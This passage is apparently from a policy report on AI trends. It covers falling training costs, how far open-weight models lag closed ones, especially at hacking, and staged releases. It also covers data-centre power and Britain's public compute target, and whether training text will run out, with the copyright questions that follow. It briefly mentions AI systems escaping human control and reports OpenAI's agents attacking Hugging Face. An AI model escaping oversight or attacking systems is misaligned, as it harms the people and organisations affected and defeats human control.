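|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 3× a year | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 2.8× a year | 4× a year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 10× a year | 15× a year | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 50× a year | 75× a year | 13 months | 2.1 years |

Two older cases are close to the fourfold rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. Both cases are too old to show whether the rate has since risen to fifteenfold.

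### Why the thirteenfold figure is different

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games at different dates. They found that the price fell about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 million cost would fall to $1 million in 1.8 years, almost the same as for training when algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. However, the 13-fold fall is in the price of using a model, not training one, so it does not confirm the training estimate.

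Competition between sellers lowers that price. Roodman and Bye suggest that this partly explains why the price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Some sellers may also be charging less than their answers cost to produce. Neither competition nor selling below cost makes training cheaper for a criminal group that has to train a model from scratch.

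The rate also depends a lot on the test. Roodman and Bye's figures range from 7-fold a year for some games to 19-fold for mathematics, and an earlier Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold.

The price of using a model is the right figure for an attacker who already has one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If the thirteenfold yearly fall in price applied to hacking, each attack would cost about $77 a year later.

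### More people gain access while the leaders move ahead

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets more performance for the same money, including the companies that already spend the most. These companies usually discover a dangerous capability first, and they have more capable models by the time small developers reach it.

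The leaders are also increasing their budgets. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a small developer can afford $1 million. If the cost of matching that run falls fourfold a year, the small developer can afford to match it after 3.3 years. If the leader's spending on training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, it will by then be about $6.4 billion, or 6,400 times the small developer's budget, up from 100 times. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's total compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the gap in budgets is still widening.

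A large lead helps if defenders can use it to protect against attacks, for instance by finding software flaws with the best model before weaker models find them. It helps much less where attack is easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues point out that even an excellent protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design. They also assume that dangerous capabilities mostly appear in large general-purpose models. The protein predictor AlphaFold took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. If a specialised biological model trained with that much compute were dangerous, many people could afford to train one from the start.

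### Using the interval to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments should use the time before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen society's defences instead of trying to contain the capability permanently. Her argument depends on the difference between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. The most advanced training runs need huge computing clusters, which governments can track. But the ability to help a novice make a known virus remains just as dangerous when it becomes cheaper, so a government trying to contain it would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers.

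She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that nuclear controls were enormously costly, but governments could enforce them to some extent because a weapon needs enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to put more effort into adaptation, alongside limits on what AI can do.

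Toner's suggestions include educating the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broader vaccines. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, which Toner supports for limited periods. Testers can also lengthen it by giving earlier warning, because her buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. If a capability improved in step with METR's time horizon, predicting it two doublings ahead would add about seven months, which is longer than most current measurements of the buffer.

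Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and find the first closed model that reached it. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) does this with Epoch AI's general capability index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different general index. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, a long-time advocate of open software, compares the length of task that models can complete.

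Two measurements cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The last row of the table is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate for models that run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500.

| Measurement | Period | Lag |
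|---|---|---|
| General index, Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index, Edwards and Emberson | average, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of task, Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Barry | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| One gaming card, Epoch AI | 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

These lags are far shorter than the years it takes for training costs to fall a hundredfold. Most attackers don't have to wait until they can afford to train a model, because a company with a large budget trains one and gives it away.

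It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure for hacking fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure rose from three months in October 2025 to four. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, posted in June, Jamie Dborin of the company Doubleword extended the trend on one popular index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. But he also showed that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

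An average lag can also be a poor guide to a particular capability. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its measured lag did not predict when open models would match them. In late October, the best open model still scored slightly below both on Epoch AI's hacking index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Open models had therefore not caught up after more than six months, although some of the scores come from only a few tests.

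### How much of the interval defenders can use

Attackers may reach a capability sooner than benchmark scores suggest. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Vincenzo Iozzo reports that open models trailed Anthropic's Opus at finding difficult software flaws, but better software around the models closed most of the gap. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

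Defenders lose more time getting protection to users. In the Firefox test, GLM-5.3 worked out how to attack the browser by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so even a defender who finds every flaw first has to deliver the fixes quickly.

However, Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they release a model. A developer that warns defenders at that stage gives them more time than the measured lag.

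The break-even value for any defence programme is the time it takes to complete. Suppose a health service can repair its known software flaws in one month, isolate its most important systems in six, and replace its oldest equipment in three years. It could finish the repairs within any of the measured lags for open models. It could isolate the systems within a seven-month lag but not a four-month one, so a better measurement could change its plan, perhaps to protect only a few hospitals at first. Replacing the equipment has to begin long before a dangerous model exists, whichever measurement is right.

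### What governments and companies have done

AISI's analysis is the clearest case of an official body using a measured lag. AISI describes the lag as the time cyber defenders have to prepare, and cites its shortness as a reason for urgency. However, it adds that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already told organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences, so the measurement strengthened existing advice.

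CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. Mozilla reports that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary framework reportedly doesn't cover open models yet. If that is right, officials may examine a closed model before its release but not an open model that matches it a few months later.

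The same article reports a dispute over whether open models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the same defences could stop many more attacks. A critic replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since Hugging Face has far more technical skill than most hospitals. A ban on open models could therefore hurt skilled defenders, and hospitals would need help with or without one.

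Staged releases can give defenders more time. Mantell and Stewart report that Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. Thirteen days is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but it is a small part of a lag of several months. A longer restriction would give partners more time to prepare, and it could also delay rivals who train their models on a stronger model's answers, because they need access to that model first.

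### Trends or choices

The current lag seems to depend at least as much on a few companies' choices as on trends in chips or algorithms. On 3 December the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had kept their models private, the lag might have been nearly twice as long. A ban on American open models would not have changed the lag that day, because the Chinese model would still have been available. If a leading company published its best model or a thief copied it, the lag could disappear immediately, and nobody could recall the copies.

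Copying from stronger models may already be shortening the lag. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the general index against GPT-5's 150, which is well within the margin of error. Even if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would explain only a threefold saving over that period. Moonshot may have made up the rest by training on stronger models' answers, but it may also have already had more efficient methods or tuned its model to the tests. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so some of the apparent saving may not be real.

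Falling costs still limit how long restraint can work, because they increase the number of developers who could release a dangerous model. Suppose each developer able to train one has a 10% chance of publishing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one publishes that year is 41% with five developers and over 99% with fifty. Governments might persuade five companies to hold back, but they would struggle to persuade everyone who could train such a model if it cost $1 million.

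The rate of cost decline therefore matters most for a government considering an agreement to withhold certain models. Suppose a model with dangerous biological skills costs $100 million to train, and the government wants to keep it out of circulation for the three years it needs to develop vaccines. It expects the agreement to fail once the training cost reaches $1 million. If the cost falls fourfold each year, the vaccines would be ready about four months before the agreement failed, but if it falls fifteenfold, they would be more than a year late.

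## Planning electricity and public computing capacity

Power stations and public supercomputers take years to deliver, so governments have to commit money and land before they know how much electricity and computing AI developers and researchers will need. Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million US homes, in about two years. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build.

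Spending is the most important component for these plans because it determines how many chips companies buy. Hardware price-performance is second, and the energy use of each chip, which determines how much electricity the computing takes, is third.

### How much companies are spending

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they planned in January, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend more than a trillion dollars in 2027. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, only $51 billion of Amazon's $79 billion in the third quarter was for its cloud business.

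Forecasters have underestimated this growth. In 2025, the research firm Dell'Oro expected worldwide spending on data centres to reach $1 trillion a year by 2029. A year later, it expected spending to reach that level in 2026, according to Network World's *Hyperscaler backlogs show growing demand for AI infrastructure* (2026).

It is less clear how long companies can pay for this. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew 23%. On those trends, spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta did spend more than their operations brought in. The four companies on Fitzgerald's list still had $62 billion left over from the previous twelve months, but that was 70% less than a year before.

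Further growth therefore depends more on lenders. The Bank of England expects large technology companies to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank puts their total debts and other commitments above $4 trillion and warns that these could come under strain if investors lower their expectations for AI revenue. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

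The Bank is concerned with the financial system and isn't forecasting AI growth. In August, a case study in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, based on Anthropic's building plans, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. Both views can be right, because lenders can lend freely and then suddenly stop. Investors are nervous. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day in October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. An electricity planner should probably worry less about the exact growth rate than about building a power line to a site whose owner then runs out of money.

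### Whether longer building times will slow growth

In mid-2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in AI computing would slow even if investors stayed willing to fund it. Investors don't want to risk a thousandfold expansion at once, so they pay for a larger cluster and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each step takes longer than the last. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about six months, but a new data centre takes one to two years, a very large one with its own power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch's best guess was that every tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the time an expansion takes. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing in about 2035, instead of 2030 as the simple trend implies.

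The argument applies to a company's total computing power, so training runs could keep growing at the same pace for another year or two by taking a larger share of it.

The evidence since then is mixed. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that late deliveries of capacity from other companies had held back spending, and that demand still exceeded supply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes an earlier pause in the growth of training runs partly to a shortage of chips and the time needed to build data centres. But annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending has risen from the 2.2-fold in Epoch's argument to threefold. Forecasts for Meta's Hyperion data centre have also moved earlier. In its 2025 article, Epoch expected it in late 2029 or 2030. In its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch expects it to have more than twice the computing power of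 today's largest site by January 2028.

How much this dispute matters to a planner depends on how far ahead they must commit. Reaching a trillion dollars in 2035 instead of 2030 means average growth of about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about two after two years and six after five years. A government can reasonably approve a data centre without settling the question, but if it can order power stations in stages, it would be unwise to order a decade's worth at once on either forecast.

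### From money to gigawatts

S&P Global (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $25–30 billion to build. At that price, the four companies' planned spending for 2026 would pay for 24 to 30 gigawatts if it all went into data centres. The true figure is lower because the total includes warehouses and other investments. The sites are also spread around the world.

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagined a US government project that combined most of the country's AI chips for a single training run by the end of 2027. They estimated that it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and need 7.4 gigawatts. Companies already planned to open gas plants in 2027 that would supply 8.8 gigawatts, so Berg and Ho concluded that electricity would not be the bottleneck.

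Berg and Ho's estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. They assume that chips perform 40% of their maximum calculations, which is normal, but they also seem to assume that the chips draw only 40% of their maximum power. Chips usually draw much more than that during a training run. At full power, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the output of the new gas plants. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic has about 1.1 gigawatts for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s. At that ratio, the equivalent of 27 million H100s would need 42 gigawatts, or perhaps half as much with the more efficient chips Berg and Ho expect. A government that planned for only 7.4 gigawatts might not build the power stations it most needed.

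National and global forecasts also disagree. In January 2025 the research institute RAND projected that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 gigawatts by 2030 if chip supply kept growing exponentially. The International Energy Agency expected all data centres, including those that don't run AI, to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI projected over 50 gigawatts for AI in the United States alone.

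US presidents acted on data centres in 2025 without having to choose among these three forecasts. In January, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land for large AI data centres. In July, President Trump replaced that order with one that speeds up federal permits for data centres, including those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Officials can apply that threshold without forecasting national demand because it refers to the size of a single project. Making land and permits available also costs little if demand turns out to be low, so both orders would have been reasonable under any of the three forecasts. The same is not true of paying for power stations, because someone has to bear the cost of any that go unused.

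The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) forecasts that the country will need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times its total data-centre capacity at the time. The government cites this forecast as a reason for AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps developers get planning permission and power. It wants each zone to support at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and one to exceed a gigawatt.

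The UK government had designated five zones by January 2026, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026). At their planned minimum sizes, the zones would supply 3 of the 4 additional gigawatts. At S&P Global's price, 4 gigawatts would cost $100–120 billion, but the zones had attracted £28.2 billion. Money may therefore limit capacity more than land does.

### Britain's twentyfold target

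The government also has to decide how much computing to own. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, recommended expanding the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers, companies and government bodies, at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford added that the investment would not have to grow twentyfold, because hardware was improving. The plan assumes in a footnote that each pound spent on chips will buy eight times as much computing by 2030. At that rate, twenty times the computing would cost 2.5 times as much as the original capacity.

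The table gives the cost of the twentyfold capacity as a multiple of the original capacity's 2025 cost. An eightfold gain over five years is about 52% a year, slightly above Epoch's present estimate of 49%. At the older estimate of 40% a year, the gain is 5.4-fold and the cost multiple is 3.7.

| Yearly improvement in price-performance | Everything bought in 2030 | A fifth bought each year, 2026–2030 |
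|---|---|---|
| 6% (the rate until mid-2024) | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| 36% (low end of Epoch's range) | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| 49% | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| 52% (the plan) | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| 66% (high end of Epoch's range) | 1.6 | 5.6 |

Clifford's remark is correct at every rate in the table, but the low multiples apply only if the government waits until 2030 to buy its chips. Steady purchases cost at least twice as much at any rate of 36% or more, so the timing of the purchases matters more than the choice between 40% and 52%. Waiting also leaves researchers without the machines in the intervening years.

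The footnote also assumes that chips will need a quarter of the power, presumably for the same calculations. The expanded Resource would then use about five times as much electricity. At the 40% yearly efficiency gain that Berg and Ho assume, it would use 3.7 times as much.

The twentyfold target is harder to justify. Clifford argues that Britain needs to "run to stand still", and he assumes in another footnote that computing requirements will keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. A twentyfold expansion would keep up only if requirements grew no faster than 1.8-fold a year. Elsewhere the plan forecasts that the training compute of frontier models will grow about 10,000-fold between 2024 and 2029, or 6.3-fold a year. The plan gives the growth of compute as a reason to expand the Resource, but a twentyfold target doesn't follow from either rate.

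Choosing a better growth rate would not have helped. The target capacity is 420 AI exaFLOPS, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. If the whole Resource ran for a year at 40% of that speed, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training run grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, that run would need 300 times as much by mid-2030. Even much slower growth would leave the Resource far behind, so its value must come from work that doesn't need a frontier-sized run, such as scientific models or safety research. Officials choosing between a twentyfold and a fortyfold expansion would learn more by asking researchers what they would do with the machines.

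The government accepted the target in its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, again because computing needs were growing. In July 2025 it committed over £1 billion to raise capacity from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that the first stage cost £250 million, so the new budget is roughly four times as large. That is close to the cost of buying everything late at a 40% yearly improvement. The government also planned to spend more in later years, reaching over £300 million in 2029. The plan's similarity to the late-buying estimate may be a coincidence, because these budgets can include buildings and staff as well as chips, but a budget of this size only makes sense if chips keep getting much cheaper.

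By January 2026 the government had opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and set aside up to £250 million for cloud computing. It also planned to expand its Cambridge supercomputer sixfold by that spring. Renting cloud capacity lets the government move to better chips without replacing its own machines, but the price includes the cloud company's profit.

The roadmap promised up to £750 million more for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, mainly for scientific simulation. Salmon recalls the long arguments between the Labour government and its predecessor over whether anyone had allocated money for that machine. In November 2026 the government published the first evaluation of the Resource, by the consultancy London Economics. It covers setup and early operation, so it is too early to judge whether the expansion is good value.

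### The forecast that growth would stall

Three years before the British plan, Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the same components to argue for a different emphasis. In *AI and Compute*, they started from an OpenAI finding that the compute used by the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They then calculated what it would cost to continue that growth.

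At Google's cloud prices, the largest model on this trend would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. By October 2024 it would have cost more than a year of the Apollo programme, adjusted for the size of the economy, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Developers would also struggle to make so many chips work together.

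Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. They advised policymakers to focus on educating and attracting researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. They also wanted the National AI Research Resource, then a proposed US programme to give researchers computing and data, to invest in skills rather than treat computing power as the main way to help.

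The old trend in training compute broke, as predicted, but growth continued at a slower rate that large companies could afford. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 used roughly a thousandth of the compute that the old trend implied for July 2025, but still about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 used in 2020. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive training run by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, far below GDP.

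Lohn and Musser had written that growth would probably slow rather than end abruptly, but their advice depended on where growth would settle in the wide range between 11.5-fold and none. Two years later, Scharre addressed that question more directly in a report for CNAS, projecting that effective compute could reach a million times GPT-4's within expected limits on cost and hardware.

A value-of-information analysis would have separated the two questions. Finding out whether 11.5-fold growth could last was worth almost nothing, because the answer was already nearly certain. Finding out how fast compute would grow afterwards was worth much more. Suppose an official in 2022 had to spend a fund on either computing or training people, with these invented losses:

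| | Growth nearly stops | Growth continues at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fund training | 1 | 9 |
| Fund computing | 6 | 2 |

An official who was 80% sure that growth would nearly stop should have funded training, which had an expected loss of 2.6, against 5.2 for the alternative. Knowing the growth rate first would have reduced the expected loss to 1.2, and two years of watching what developers built would have revealed most of the answer at little expense. If holding back half the fund until then added 0.5 to the loss, the total expected loss would have been 2.4, slightly less than the 2.6 from committing everything at once. So even an official who found Lohn and Musser convincing had a reason to commit only part of the money to following their advice.

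Lohn and Musser's advice may have been right anyway for the National AI Research Resource. They doubted that the resource could match the computing power of the largest research centres, and the British figures suggest they were correct. If a public programme can't reach the frontier at either growth rate, it makes sense to spend a good share of its budget on people. Lohn and Musser's forecast mattered more to governments deciding whether to support new power stations and chip factories, which take the longest to build.

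## Responding to a possible shortage of training data

More computing power helps to train better models only if developers have enough material to train on. If human-written text is about to run out, a government might loosen copyright rules to give developers more of it, or pay for public data collections. It might also expect AI progress to slow, and put off precautions. Writers and publishers could instead conclude that scarce text is worth more and that the law should help them charge for it.

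### How much text there is

The best-known estimate of how much text is available comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024). The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, the paper puts the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

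Villalobos and colleagues then lowered their estimate because only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed. They also raised it because developers can use the same text several times, which they thought could be worth up to five times as much text. The adjustments roughly cancel out, leaving the 300 trillion tokens given earlier, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

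They projected use in two ways and gave each equal weight. One extends the past growth of the largest datasets, about 2.4-fold a year, from roughly 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from training compute. A standard rule for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute is to use 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers). Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so

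$$\text{tokens} = \sqrt{\tfrac{20}{6} \times \text{training compute}}$$

The median date for using the whole stock of training data is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. By then, a training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 100 times as much as Grok 4 took. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it would reach that level in mid-2028.

Developers often "overtrain" smaller models, using more text than the rule recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) calculate that fivefold overtraining would bring the projected shortage forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. Meta overtrained what was then the largest Llama 3 model about tenfold.

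### Why the date moved

The 2022 version predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, half from the web and half from sources such as books and scientific papers. Datasets did grow about as large as it predicted, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, but the stock was much larger than estimated.

Two findings raised the estimated stock of usable training text. Carefully filtered web text was found to train better models than hand-picked collections, which increased the estimate about fivefold. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues then showed that models can learn from the same text several times with little loss, which increased it by another factor of two to five. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a stock thirty times as large lasts just under four years longer, and the projected date for running out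 moved by that much.

Bengio and colleagues still used the old figure in February 2026, writing that the public internet has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that datasets are already approaching this limit. An official who read only one estimate would think either that text had nearly run out or that plenty was left, depending on whether they read this figure or the 2024 revision. Much of the difference comes from how strictly each estimate defines quality and whether it counts repeated use.

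### Substitutes for human writing

A model learns less from each further pass over the same text, though better training methods might help it learn more. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports experiments in which sparse training, which leaves many of a model's connections unused, got more out of limited data. The experiments covered models of up to about 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

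AI models can also write training text. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But models trained mainly on other models' output can lose the variety of human writing and get worse with each generation, a problem called model collapse. Mixing in human text reduces the risk.

Developers can largely avoid this problem on tasks with checkable answers. A model can attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times, and the developer keeps the attempts that pass a check. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have trained models on millions of reasoning chains produced this way. This is harder for creative writing or strategic planning, where developers cannot check the answers automatically.

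The other options look worse. Using private messages and closed social media could bring the total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues think this would delay a shortage by only a year and a half and would gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is impractical on this scale, since ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

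### Whether text has slowed progress

Training data shows signs of scarcity. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) reports that firms buy printed books from before 2022, between a thousand and a million at a time, because the web is now full of AI-generated text. But even a million books, at 100,000 words each, hold only about 125 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the estimated stock of training data, so the buyers must want the books for their quality.

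Shortages are also worse in some subjects and languages. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists high-quality code, mathematics, medicine and languages other than English as areas of shortage. According to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content and English about 49%. If the usable stock divides the same way, it contains about 4 trillion tokens of Chinese, roughly a quarter of the number Meta used to train Llama 3. Yet the best Chinese open model is about three months behind the leading closed ones, presumably in part because models can also learn from English text.

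According to McCandlish's disclosure about Claude, Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula above, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, or 58 trillion with tenfold overtraining, both well below 300 trillion. The formula is only a rough guide for current models, because some of their compute goes into later training that uses little new text. But this comparison also suggests that the total volume of text did not limit these models.

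METR's time horizons have also been doubling faster than before. Progress might have been faster still with more good text, and scarcity has probably pushed companies towards tasks whose results can be checked. But there is no visible slowdown that a shortage of text would explain.

A government shouldn't postpone safety measures because it expects text to run out in 2028. Even if the date is right and every substitute fails, developers could keep enlarging their models while using the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could improve models as much as up to another hundredfold increase in compute would, before the gains levelled off. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes almost three years. Villalobos and colleagues also expect developers to find ways around the shortage.

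### What officials did with the estimate

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) mentions the estimate in its technical background, with a footnote to Villalobos and colleagues. In the next paragraph, the Office calls it an open question how much data a developer needs. The Office advised letting the licensing market develop "without government intervention", as quoted in Baker Botts' *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*. It would consider compulsory licences only where the market had clearly failed, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*. The market can fail whether text is scarce or plentiful.

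In December 2024 the British government proposed, as its preferred option, letting developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out. It dropped that preference in March 2026. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this to strong views among 11,520 responses, gaps in the evidence, and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. The accompanying economic assessment, the UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites Epoch AI for data on AI models but not on the stock of text.

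The EU's exceptions for text and data mining date from 2019 and its first data strategy from 2020, so an estimate published in 2022 can't have influenced either. Bengio and colleagues discuss data as a possible bottleneck, but their report makes no policy recommendations, so it can only serve as background.

The estimate has had little influence mainly because these disputes are about rights and fairness. A novelist's claim to be paid for her work doesn't depend on whether the web holds 100 trillion tokens or 1,000 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues themselves acknowledge strong arguments for compensating creators. The British government also knows of no frontier model trained in UK data centres. As long as developers can train in more permissive countries, British copyright law has little effect on how much text they can get.

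### When scarcity gives writers bargaining power

The stock could still matter to a government deciding whether to rely on licensing. Suppose rights-holders form a single body that can refuse access to a share *r* of the usable stock *S*, and a developer needs *D* tokens. The refusal leaves the developer short only if

$$r > 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

The table gives this break-even share, using the formula for compute to work out *D*.

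| Training run | Text needed | Stock of 100 trillion | Stock of 300 trillion | Stock of 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 trillion | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 59% | 86% | 96% |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 129 trillion | any share | 57% | 87% |

With a stock of 300 trillion tokens, rights-holders who could withhold 70% of the text would have real power over a developer planning the largest of these runs. With 1,000 trillion, they would not. A government that wanted licensing to work without further legislation would therefore have a reason to care which figure is right. Machine-generated text reduces the amount of human-written text the developer needs, so rights-holders would have to withhold a larger share to have this power.

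Rights-holders are getting better at withholding their content from AI developers. By one estimate in the British assessment, 79% of the top news sites use some protection against AI scraping. Reddit began requiring permission to use its data, then signed deals with OpenAI and Google. But most websites don't have such protection, and some crawlers ignore it.

The calculation treats all text as interchangeable, which suits ordinary web pages but not specialist works. According to the British assessment, owners of hard-to-replace material will probably have the most bargaining power. In their case, *S* is the amount of text on their subject, which could be tiny.

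Price also limits how much data developers can license. HarperCollins reportedly agreed a deal with Microsoft that paid authors $2,500 a book. At 125,000 tokens a book, that is two cents a token. At that price, a dataset the size of Llama 3's would cost $300 billion, and a licence for 100,000 books would cost $250 million, half the price of a $500 million training run. The book licence would be worth paying for only if getting the same improvement another way, such as with more compute, would cost more. A licence that covered several models would be easier to justify.

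India has considered a scheme that would remove this bargaining. Under a government working paper from December 2025, developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained but would have to pay for a mandatory licence. Owners couldn't refuse to license their work, so their income would depend on the licence rate rather than on whether text was scarce.

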